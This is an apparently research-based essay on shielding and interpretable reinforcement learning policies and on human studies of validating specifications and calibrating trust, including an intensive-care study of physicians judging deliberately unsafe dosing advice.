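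In their illustration, a vehicle is 4 metres behind an obstacle, and its operator asks why it isn't allowed to keep its speed. The first tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second allows only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres. The third shows that at the current speed the gap will shrink to 2 metres in one step, after which even braking can't prevent a collision.

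The table compares the sizes of these explanations with the shields themselves. The last column is an average.

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Whole shield as one tree (nodes) | Tree of situations (nodes) | Tree of actions (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

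The first tree classifies every state in the model correctly, so it doesn't have the fidelity problem of a tree that imitates a neural network. Its small size depends partly on the expert's vocabulary. In a task where the agent crosses a frozen lake, for instance, the researchers supplied tests for the distance to the nearest hole in each direction. They measured explainability by counting nodes and left a user study for future work, so they haven't shown that people understand these short explanations.

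Some shields never exist as a complete table. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute the risk of each action just before the agent needs it, which avoids days of computation in advance. They tested this on a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake through corridors. The screen colours each corridor from green to red according to its risk, so a spectator can see which way is currently dangerous. Nobody can read the whole shield before the game starts, so a reviewer would have to examine the model and the method of calculation instead.

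As with the hand-written cart-pole shield, a reader can inspect the limit but not the policy inside it. For example, when the first tree of Rieder and colleagues classifies a situation as safe, the shield allows every action and gives no further explanation. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent that played the submarine game Seaquest. Their two rules required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and forbade it to surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The agent obeyed both rules and scored about the same as without them. A reader of the rules would know when the submarine must surface, but not whether it spends the rest of its time rescuing divers or shooting at enemies.

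### What happens when the shield comes off

If an agent learned the limits during training, engineers could eventually remove the shield and rely on the policy. But an agent that never experiences the consequences of a dangerous action gets little training signal to avoid it.

Some designs teach the agent that dangerous actions are good. If the agent chooses to drive at a wall and the shield makes it turn, the training program can credit the reward for turning to the choice to drive at the wall. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield always corrects the action, but they add that the shield must then stay on permanently. Penalising each correction doesn't remove the need for the shield, because the final policy can still include unsafe actions.

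Könighofer and colleagues measured the effect in Snake by training four kinds of agent. The first had no shield and learned from its own collisions. The second had a strict shield that blocked any move with more than a 1 percent risk but gave no feedback. The other two had "informed" shields, which also deducted 100 points for every blocked action. One of these used the same 1 percent limit, and the other blocked only moves with more than a 50 percent risk.

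The next table shows the results for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks by cutting off its opponent. Each figure is the number of wins in 1,000 games after training.

| How the agent trained | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no feedback | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient informed shield | 741 | 925 |

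The four agents performed almost equally well when a shield was active during the games. Without one, the agent trained with a shield that gave no feedback did worst. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that such agents fail to learn the safety constraints. The agent that had received feedback from its shield did better, but it still won fewer games than the agent trained without a shield.

They found a similar pattern with a more cautious agent that concentrated on collecting apples. Training with the strict informed shield clearly reduced its collisions in games without a shield, while training with the lenient one made little difference. The agent trained without a shield was again the safest. The researchers suggest that the informed shield's feedback may come too early to be clear, because it penalises a move that could lead to a crash several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent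 receives its penalty when it crashes.

Carr and colleagues found that withdrawing a shield gradually during training led to far fewer violations than switching it off suddenly. They used six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings, such as reaching an exit without meeting a patrolling robot. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes. On average, agents without a shield violated the specification in 3,153 of them, and agents with a permanent shield never did. Other agents lost their shield after 1,000 episodes. There were 1,867 violations when it was switched off suddenly, but only 27 when it was applied less and less often.

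The order was the same in tests after training, with 1,023 violations for agents that had never had a shield, 502 after a sudden switch-off, 5 after a gradual switch-off and none with the shield still on.

The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because only one let its agents keep learning as the shield was removed. Könighofer and colleagues stopped training first, so their agents could not learn from the collisions that followed. The agents of Carr and colleagues continued to learn while the shield was gradually withdrawn. Rewards were also rare in their tasks, and unshielded agents often failed to learn at all, which makes shielding look better by comparison. Gradual withdrawal can evidently teach an agent most of a limit, but it still left five violations, and compliance is no longer guaranteed once the shield is gone.

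The Snake agent that won 698 games without a shield and 906 with one has faults that the shield hides. These faults would matter if an engineer later ran the policy without the shield, or if the safety model were wrong in situations where the policy had never learned to act safely.

### Safety models that a program writes

Building a safety model takes time and specialist knowledge, so researchers have begun to automate it. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer present the Python library TempestPy and a set of grid-world tasks, MiniGridSafe. For these tasks, a program generates the safety model from the environment's definition. The user then states the property to check, such as the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and sets a threshold, such as 0.05. A few more lines of code attach the shield to the agent.

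The shields worked well on the slippery cliff task, where the agent has to reach a goal without sliding into lava. Shields with thresholds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent kept violations low and led to high rewards early in training. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava.

The generated model is readable, with named formulas for features such as slippery tiles. Pranger and Könighofer present this as a way for newcomers to learn how such models work, but they also write that the user "is not required to write or inspect this model". The tool thus makes the safety model easier to inspect but removes the main occasion for inspecting it.

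In a simulated grid, a shield can rely on its safety model because the environment and the model come from the same definition and can't disagree. But the model can be wrong about a real floor. If an engineer enters a 1 percent chance of slipping when the real chance is 5 percent, the simulator and the shield will both use 1 percent. The agent will then do well in every simulated test, and the mistake will show up only on the real floor. Building the simulator and the safety model separately gives the engineer a chance to notice that they disagree.

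Outside these grid worlds, users still have to write the model themselves, along with a function that translates what the agent observes into a state of the model, for instance by rounding a measured distance. This function can also contain mistakes, and it appears in neither the specification nor the model. The researchers plan to generate models automatically for other software, including a library for simulated robots.

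### Changing a limit without retraining

When a limit is only a penalty in the training reward, changing it requires retraining. If a hospital decided that low blood pressure begins at 60 rather than 55, the developers of the AI Clinician would have to recalculate the penalties and train a new policy, and its other recommendations might change too.

*Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications* (Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, 2026) proposes keeping such rules outside the policy, in a document that both people and the agent can read. The document would be a knowledge graph, which stores facts as labelled links between things. It would state when each action is possible, the hard limits, and preferences among the behaviours that remain. The agent would consult it before each action, and a shield would enforce the limits. The hospital could then change 55 to 60 in one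 place, and an auditor could see who had changed it and when.

This would make the limit easier to inspect and much easier to correct. However, Khandelwal and colleagues' work is a position paper, and it lists the design of specifications and the guarantees among the open problems. The Snake results suggest that loosening a rule could be difficult. Tightening a rule only removes options, but loosening one allows actions that the old shield always blocked. The agent may know nothing about the consequences of these actions, and its untested estimates could lead it to choose them.

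### Whether anyone still needs to read the policy

Supporters of shields can argue that a guarantee makes it unnecessary to read the policy. The proof in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* doesn't depend on how the agent learns or what is inside it. Developers can retrain or replace the network and the guarantee still holds, but anyone who had read the old policy would have to read the new one. Reading also can't prove that a policy has no faults, since even a careful reader may miss one. And the safety model can be far smaller than the problem the policy has to solve, as in Pac-Man, where it leaves out the dots.

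This argument is strong when the concern is whether the system will take a particular forbidden action. For a well-understood machine such as the water tank, a shield is better evidence about that than any inspection of a neural network could be.

But someone still has to check the specification and the safety model, because the proof assumes that both are correct. An expert in the task has to judge whether the flow rates are right, whether the ghosts in a large maze behave like those in a small one, and whether the list of forbidden events is complete. That expert may not be able to read temporal logic. A guarantee doesn't show whether people notice mistakes when they read a specification, so that has to be tested in experiments. The review lists obtaining a reliable model among the unsolved problems of shielding. It also raises the question of how to explain shields "in ways that increase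 trust", though a good explanation should reduce trust if the model is wrong.

A safety guarantee also doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the patrolling robots couldn't reach. This behaviour would have satisfied a specification that only prohibited being caught, but the agent averaged −100 points, when the best possible result was 991.

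A shielded AI Clinician would still have the same gap. Festor and colleagues mention hazards they did not include in their four definitions, such as giving fluids rapidly to a patient with heart failure. A shield built from those definitions could allow that dose, and a proof that the system obeyed all four would not alert a doctor to the danger.

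## Whether people find faults by reading

The argument that users can trust a policy because it encodes expert knowledge depends on people finding the policy's faults when they inspect it. Researchers have sometimes done so. Delfosse and colleagues, for example, discovered from a decision tree that their own Pong agent was following the opponent's paddle. In experiments with other readers, people could usually work out what a small, readable policy would do in one situation, but they often approved rules that allowed failure.

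Tracing a policy is a different task from validating it. A reader traces a policy by following it from one state to its action, and validates a policy or specification by judging whether it will do what people want in every case it allows. Silva and Gombolay's cart-pole rule, which pushes left when the cart is right of centre and otherwise pushes right, is easy to trace: if the cart is at position 2, the rule pushes left. A reader could answer a hundred such questions correctly without noticing that the rule ignores the pole. To validate the rule, the reader has to think of cases that nobody has given them, such as a cart right of centre with a pole already falling to the right.

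To approve a rule, a reader has to rule out every bad case, whereas finding one is enough to reject it. Tracing questions are also much easier to write and mark, which may explain why studies of readable policies use them so often.

### Following one decision

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three cart-pole policies in an online questionnaire: a decision tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network. The researchers trained and discretised the tree and the list. They simplified the network by reducing its weights to two values and removing its nonlinear functions, so participants could do the calculation without too much frustration. Participants worked out what each policy would do in five states, then rated how understandable and usable it was.

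Participants rated the tree and the list well above the network and finished faster with both. When the researchers showed them the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The results section reports ratings and times but not how many actions people got right, so it supports the claim that trees are quicker and more pleasant to use, but not that people follow them more accurately. The larger study by Slack and colleagues is better evidence for accuracy, because its participants followed a tree more accurately than a very small network.

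None of the questions were about which policy was better. The tree kept the pole up longer on average than the rule list, but someone could trace both policies without error and still not learn this.

Two later studies used a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended SILVER, a method for turning a neural-network policy into a readable one, to games with many actions. Qian and Zhao showed the tree and four game states to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning and asked which action the tree would choose. They also timed the answers and asked how much participants trusted the tree.

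Qian and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 50 people. One question sets feature 2 to 6,188, feature 4 to 765 and feature 12 to 6,893. In the tree from Qian and Zhao, the reader checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 at most 2,305 and feature 2 at most 6,695. All three are, so the answer is action 7. The features have no meaningful names, so the reader can answer without knowing the game.

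The four questions do not fit the tree in Qian and colleagues' paper. That tree first tests feature 13, and none of the questions gives a value for it. The questions do fit the earlier tree, so it is unclear which tree the 50 participants read.

Both papers also describe a task in which participants watched paired clips of the original policy and a readable one playing the game, and rated how much they trusted each. But the questions that tested understanding covered only one tree, so they can show at most that people are able to follow that tree. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method substantially improves people's understanding of the agent, but to show an improvement, the researchers would have had to give other participants a different explanation, or none. Both papers acknowledge that the researchers tested only one game and one readable policy, and propose broader studies.

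### Rating a policy as understandable

Asking people how well they understand a policy is easier still, but their answers may have little to do with how good the policy is. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) presents decision trees that imitate doctors' decisions and adapt to each patient's history. One task was to predict whether a doctor would order a brain scan to investigate possible Alzheimer's disease.

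The researchers gave five practising British clinicians a short presentation on several kinds of policy, without revealing which one was the researchers' own. The clinicians then scored out of ten how well they could understand each policy's decision-making.

The table lists those scores alongside how well the policies predicted scans and, in a separate task, antibiotic prescriptions in intensive care. The prediction figures are the probability that a policy gives a higher rank to a visit where the doctor acted than to one where the doctor did not. A figure of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

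| Policy | Clinicians' score | Predicting scans | Predicting antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tree without patient history | 9.3 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| POETREE's adaptive tree | 8.3 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Regions on a map of possible diagnoses | 7.3 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Neural network with memory | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The tree with the highest score predicted scans only slightly better than a coin toss, and antibiotics no better than a coin toss. To predict scans, it used only the current severity of the patient's symptoms and the result of the previous visit's scan, while doctors also consider what happened earlier. The adaptive tree had the second-highest score and the best predictions, so a policy can be understandable and still predict well.

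Nobody had asked the clinicians to judge accuracy, so they did not overlook the simple tree's weakness. They may have been right that the tree was the easiest to understand. But a high understandability score is not evidence that experts have checked a policy and found it sound.

The clinicians did criticise the map of possible diagnoses on medical grounds. The map places each patient inside a triangle according to how likely they are to be healthy, be mildly impaired or have dementia. The clinicians pointed out that a triangle hides the usual progression from health through mild impairment to dementia, and that patients often fall on a continuum. A reader without medical training would probably have missed this. With only five clinicians, the survey is limited evidence, as Pace and colleagues acknowledge, but it suggests that experts can spot a questionable assumption when a policy is expressed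 in terms they know.

### Judging every case that a rule allows

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested validation directly in *STL*. The title stands for signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how quantities may change over time. The 62 participants came from a university's volunteer pool, which includes members of the general public, and from research groups in formal methods, the field that develops such languages and the proofs based on them.

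The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Each case showed a starting position and a specification for blue's movements. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
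- It is invalid, because a plan can satisfy it and still lose.

Participants first learned the rules and the notation, and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60 and rated their confidence in every answer. They earned extra money for correct answers.

A made-up specification for this kind of game shows why the task is difficult. Suppose blue starts at home and must satisfy

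F(at flag) and F(at home) and G(not at red)

where F means "at some time" and G means "always". Blue must reach the flag at some time, be at home at some time and always stay clear of red. It is easy to picture a winning plan that fits: blue walks to the flag and comes back. But blue is already at home when the game starts, which satisfies F(at home) before anyone has moved. It can then walk to the flag and stay there forever, satisfying the whole specification without winning. A correct version would be

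F(at flag and F(at home)) and G(not at red)

This requires blue to be at home after it reaches the flag. The two versions differ only in where one bracket closes, which doesn't affect the plan most readers would think of first.

On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33 percent, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time without reading anything would give about 50 percent.

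Siu and colleagues showed participants specifications as formulas, indented English text and decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy among the three formats, although participants tended to prefer the English text and several said it helped to have the symbols explained. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't fully explain the low scores. The harder part seems to be working out everything that a set of rules permits.

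The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, although there was a slight trend toward more mistakes on complex ones. The specifications ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, and the researchers describe them as simple compared with the rules that all but the simplest mobile robots would need.

These results are most relevant to shields, whose guarantees depend on someone checking the specification. They apply less directly to learned policies, because a decision tree in this experiment described the plans blue was allowed to make, whereas a tree-shaped policy gives an action for each state. But to validate such a policy, readers must also imagine situations in which it could go wrong.

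### Putting a formula into words

Siu and colleagues also examined what researchers mean when they call a specification readable. They searched for papers on temporal logic that mentioned interpretability, explainability or transparency, and found 25 from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited social science research in support, but none built that research into its method. None had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

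One example in their paper is a formula that Aasi and colleagues published in work on learning such rules from data:

(A and B) or (not A and C)

A = G[470, 491] (z < 1.69)

B = G[473, 490] (v ≥ 3.31)

C = F[473, 491] (y < 10.54)

The square brackets give periods of time, and v is the velocity in the y direction. If z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, v must be at least 3.31 throughout 473 to 490. If z does not stay below 1.69, y must fall below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491.

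That translation is accurate, but a reader could still misunderstand it. "Not A" is true if z is at 1.69 for a single moment, so z doesn't have to be high for the whole period. Similarly, y only has to fall below 10.54 once. For example, if z reaches 1.7 at time 480 and y falls to 10 at time 475, the formula is satisfied whatever the velocity is. The reader has to know already why these numbers matter and whether such a run would be acceptable, because the formula doesn't include that information.

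Siu and colleagues review earlier studies of trained readers, which found a similar gap between recognising symbols and understanding their consequences. In one of them, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer tested students in a course on Z, another specification language. The students were right 89 percent of the time about individual symbols, 79 percent about logical implications and 63 percent about incomplete operations.

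Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday reasoning, particularly when a specification referred to real things. Meaningful names may therefore have a drawback. A name such as "pole angle" lets a reader notice that a rule ignores the pole, but it may also lead the reader to assume that a rule using the pole angle is sensible.

### The tendency to approve

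Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment were usually right when a specification was valid and usually wrong when it allowed blue to lose, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. It is especially worrying in a safety review, whose purpose is to catch rules that allow failure.

The researchers suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. In the made-up example, a reader who pictures blue fetching the flag and returning home has no obvious reason to also picture blue standing at the flag forever. The researchers also cite psychological research showing that people take longer to process negative cases and tend to avoid the extra effort.

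Across all 62 participants, those more familiar with formal methods tended to give more correct answers, but the correlation was only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. Participants rated their own familiarity, and the researchers lowered some of the ratings, such as those of a few people who had counted everyday arithmetic as knowledge of formal logic.

The 13 participants who qualified as familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other 49 were only slightly more confident when they were right. A manager who asked reviewers in either group how sure they were would have learned almost nothing about which approvals to check again. However, 13 is a small group, and a larger study might detect a modest difference.

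The same bias can affect tracing. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, who had asked logic students and researchers whether a particular run satisfied a formula. These participants did better than those in the capture-the-flag study, as expected, since they had relevant training, one run to check and only two possible answers. But they also had more trouble when the correct answer was no.

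Greenman and colleagues also found that people tended to translate formulas into English fairly well but made many mistakes when translating English into formulas. An expert may therefore write a specification that doesn't express what they meant, and a reviewer who can translate it correctly may still approve it.

### Seeing the formula and missing the error

People can also overlook an error even when its cause is visible. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with models that estimate apartment prices. These models make one-off predictions and are not policies, but the four experiments had 3,800 participants in total, far more than any of the policy studies.

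In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Some worked without a model, and the rest saw one that used either two features or eight. Half of those with a model could see its formula, while the others saw only its predictions. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

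People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so the transparent model succeeded on the usual test of simulatability.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who were shown the formula could have seen why, yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than participants who weren't shown it. The researchers found the same thing in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national average.

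People who saw the model's eight-feature formula were worse at guessing its predictions than people who saw no formula. The researchers suspected that the details had overloaded participants and distracted them from the apartment itself.

Two more experiments support that explanation. In one, participants estimated every price before learning about the model. Those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw the formula in the earlier experiments. In the other, the researchers told some participants which apartments had unusual layouts, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared.

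The second remedy depends on someone knowing which cases are unusual. For a learned policy, a program could flag states the agent rarely met in training. This might direct people's attention to the right places, but it would not help with a fault like the one in Pong, where the agent behaved in the same questionable way in ordinary states.

The participants were members of the public estimating prices, and nobody had asked them to audit the model. Someone told to look for faults and given time to study the formula might do better. But an operator who supervises a readable policy while doing another job is in much the same position as the participants. None of the studies described so far planted a fault in a trained policy and asked people to find it, which would be the most direct test of whether inspection works.

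### Whether training or examples would help

Siu and colleagues don't claim that real reviewers would be right only 45 percent of the time, because their task was new to every participant and the training was short. Even experts in formal methods rarely validate specifications by hand, and more often write them or use them in proofs. Real users would also have some idea of how often a familiar system's rules are sound, and they might take more care if a mistake could get them fired or injure someone.

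Some of these differences could make the problem worse. A user who knows that a system's rules are nearly always sound may approve the next one even more readily. Real specifications are also likely to be longer, and in real use opponents and obstacles move.

The researchers propose training people to look for broken rules, as auditors and quality inspectors learn to do. In a follow-up also titled *STL*, the same group (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tried a different kind of training called active learning, a standard teaching method in which students work with the material instead of only receiving it. The follow-up's subtitle begins "Still Tricky Logic" and ends "Even When Showing Your Work", which suggests that the method did not make validation easy.

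Siu and colleagues also propose showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that reviewers could not simply agree with the one they are given. The made-up example would be easier this way, because a reader who saw both versions would have to ask why one bracket closes in a different place.

They also suggest showing example runs alongside the rules. *STL Debugger*, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), does this for people who write specifications. The user writes a formula, looks at examples of what it means, often finds that it differs from what they intended, and revises it. The researchers used it while translating dangerous traffic scenarios from an automated driving standard into formulas. They report that it helped them too, although they have backgrounds in logic. This is encouraging, but it is their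 own experience, not a test with other users.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) goes further and removes the need to read a formula. A person labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable and answers questions in ordinary language. The program chooses what to ask and works out the specification from the responses. In capture the flag, such a program could show blue walking to the flag and staying there. Anyone who knows the game would reject that run, including people who would have approved the faulty formula.

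This approach replaces a hard validation task with judgements about single runs. The person then depends on the program to choose revealing examples, and a wrong label could lead the program to the wrong rule. The researchers have left a user study and the problem of wrong labels to future work.

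## Trust, trustworthiness and how they are measured

The third premise of the argument for encoded knowledge is that people's trust follows what they find when they inspect a policy. Yet even people who find every fault might keep using a policy with a serious problem, or refuse to use one with no faults. To test the premise, researchers need to measure how good the policy is, what people think of it and what they do with it, but many studies measure only what people think.

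### An attitude, an action and a property of the system

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, such as leaving an autopilot switched on. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload and people's confidence in their own skill.

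Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and it can vary with the system's purpose. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) therefore tie it to a "contract", meaning a stated expectation. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it can meet that expectation. If the safety model is correct, a shielded water tank is trustworthy for the contract "never overflow", but the shield guarantees nothing about energy use.

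Trust can be high when trustworthiness is low. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the first failure misuse and the second disuse.

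People's reliance on a system can also differ from their trust in it. Suppose a junior doctor distrusts a program that recommends drug doses, but follows it because the patient is getting worse, no senior colleague is answering the phone, and the doctor has never prescribed the drug. The hospital's records would look the same if the doctor had trusted the program completely. Conversely, an operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on.

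Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how well a person's trust separates better systems from worse ones, and specificity, which is how well it separates the parts or functions of one system. Specificity matters for shielded policies because a policy may perform much worse without its shield, as some of the Snake agents did. A well-informed operator would trust those agents more with the shield than without it, and a single question about "the system" would not measure that difference.

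### Trust with the right cause

Trust can match a system's quality by luck. Suppose a hospital manager trusts any program with a well-designed interface, and one such program happens to be excellent. The manager's trust is at the right level, but it would not fall if the next update ruined the program's recommendations.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure their trust again. A larger change in response means that more of the trust was warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction (2023)* likewise distinguishes warranted trust from appropriate trust, which need not be warranted.

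The third premise is a causal claim of this kind, so one trust rating for one policy can't test it. Researchers need at least two policies that differ in quality. For example, they could show people both the cart-pole rule that ignores the pole and a rule that uses the pole's angle and angular velocity. If people trusted both equally, being able to read the rules would not have helped them calibrate their trust.

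Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. In the first, a person understands how the system reasons and sees that this matches their own idea of good reasoning. Even a small decision tree for a specialist task can't give a layperson this kind of trust, because they don't know what good reasoning about the task looks like. Encoded expert knowledge is therefore most useful to readers who already share some of it.

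The second route is evidence from outside the system, such as test results, past performance or an expert's approval. A patient uses this route when they trust a treatment policy because specialists checked its rules. That trust is only as sound as the check, and people who validate rules tend to approve faulty ones.

### Ratings, predictions and decisions

Most researchers measure trust by asking people to rate it. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 24 used only participants' own reports, seven combined those reports with other measures, and two measured only behaviour. Twelve of the 33 did not define trust.

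Trust ratings are easy to collect and a direct way to learn about an attitude. But Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust arises only when the person has something to lose. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness.

A higher trust rating is also an improvement only if the policy deserves it. Suppose one policy completes its task safely in 95 percent of runs and another in 60 percent. On a five-point scale, people first rate them 3.5 and 2.5. After seeing an explanation of each, they rate both 4.5. The average rating has risen by 1.5 points, but people no longer trust the better policy more than the worse one. Researchers who tested only the better policy would report that explanations improve trust, and they could not detect this problem from their data.

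Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated doesn't establish whether it is. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 people in South Korea, each about an AI system they had used. People who trusted their system more also tended to say that their trust matched its performance. Someone who trusts a poor system too much would probably say the same. Rehman acknowledges that these answers may differ from actual calibration. The survey could not check this because it had no independent record of how the systems performed.

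A second method is to ask people to predict what the agent will do. Their answers are right or wrong, which avoids some of the problems with ratings, but the method measures understanding rather than trust. Someone who correctly predicts that a robot will drive into a wall understands it well and has good reason to distrust it. People who predict an agent's behavior well also don't necessarily rely on it sensibly. In the apartment-price experiments, the people who predicted the model best still stayed too close to its worst estimate.

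The third method is to record whether people follow, change or reject the system's advice. This is the closest of the three to what matters in practice, but the study must include both good and bad advice, because a doctor who rejects every recommendation catches all the dangerous ones but gets no benefit from the system.

### Doctors at a simulated bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) recorded such decisions from 38 intensive-care physicians. The task was to choose doses of fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis, which is what the AI Clinician was built to do.

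The physicians worked in a simulation suite with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. For each patient, they did the following:

1. They examined the patient and the records, chose doses for the next hour, rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a second opinion.
2. They saw the AI's recommendation and rated how far they agreed with it.
3. They chose doses again, and again said how confident they were and whether they wanted a second opinion.
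4. They said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

Each physician saw six patients, for a total of 228 trials. The advice was safe for four patients and unsafe for two. "Unsafe" meant an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a sharp increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The first recommendation was always safe, so that everyone began with some trust in the system.

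The researchers wrote the advice themselves, without using an AI, and told the physicians so only afterwards. They displayed it with four kinds of explanation that a reinforcement learning system could plausibly offer: how much better the recommended action's Q-value was than the alternatives', how the dose would change the predicted risk of death, which five patient measurements mattered most, and which three training examples had influenced the advice most.

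| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Physician wanted a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average number of looks at the AI screen | 700 | 960 |

The physicians clearly told safe recommendations from unsafe ones, but they would still have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead and stopped about 44 of the 152 safe ones.

The paper's abstract reports a more flattering result, that 92 percent of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, compared with 29 percent for safe advice. The 92 percent includes physicians who would not have stopped the advice but asked for senior help, which Festor and colleagues reasonably expect would usually have led to its rejection. The 29 percent excludes such requests. Including them would raise it to at least 36 percent, because physicians asked for help that often after seeing safe advice. Excluding them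 from both figures gives 83 percent for unsafe advice and 29 percent for safe advice.

A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, far more than a hospital would accept from a real system. If only one in 50 were unsafe and the physicians behaved the same way, then in every 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. About one stop in 18 would prevent an unsafe dose. Physicians would probably adjust to a system like that, but the experiment can't show how.

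Another measure of reliance gave a different picture. Festor and colleagues calculated how far each physician moved toward the advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

If a physician first chose 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, saw advice to give 300 and settled on 150, they moved 50 of the 200 millilitres toward the advice, an influence of 0.25. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A physician can evidently refuse to let a machine give a dose and still move some way toward it. Those who moved most after unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which offers some protection in a hospital where senior help is available.

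### Where the doctors' judgement came from

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. They looked at the AI screen 37 percent more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look significantly more at the explanations. They also did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient more often, as they might have if they were trying to work out what had gone wrong.

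Their judgement most likely came from their own medical knowledge. They had examined the patient and chosen a dose before they saw any advice, so an extreme recommendation would have stood out against that dose, whatever explanation came with it. If so, they relied on their knowledge of sepsis and hardly used what they learned about the AI.

The eye-tracking data can't prove this, because they are missing half the physicians and may have missed a small difference. The physicians might also have read the explanations equally often in both cases but used them to reach different conclusions. The experiment had no group that received the same advice without explanations, which would have helped to answer the question. The advice also didn't come from a policy, so physicians could not have traced a bad dose to a fault in a policy, however carefully they read the explanations.

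Judging advice by its result works well when the error is large and the user is an expert, but it would work less well for a moderately wrong dose. It could also lead doctors to reject unusual advice that was better than normal practice, which is what developers of such systems hope to provide. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Inspecting the policy could be most useful in these cases, but the experiment contained only extreme errors.

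Other people's opinions also influenced whether some physicians accepted the AI's advice. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to talk the physician out of stopping the advice. Two physicians, both junior, gave way and accepted advice they had intended to stop. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the technology's benefits, limits and legal position could have prevented this.

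The study is good evidence that intensive-care doctors can catch extreme errors, but it doesn't test the effects of encoded knowledge. None of the advice came from the AI Clinician or the version retrained with penalties for hazards, so the results can't show whether that retraining would lead doctors to trust the system.

### Explanations people like and explanations that help

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) gave people a policy to read. It was a decision tree, three tests deep, that drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway. They chose it from 200 policies that people had specified in an earlier project, and presented the same rules in four formats: a tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, and a short program.

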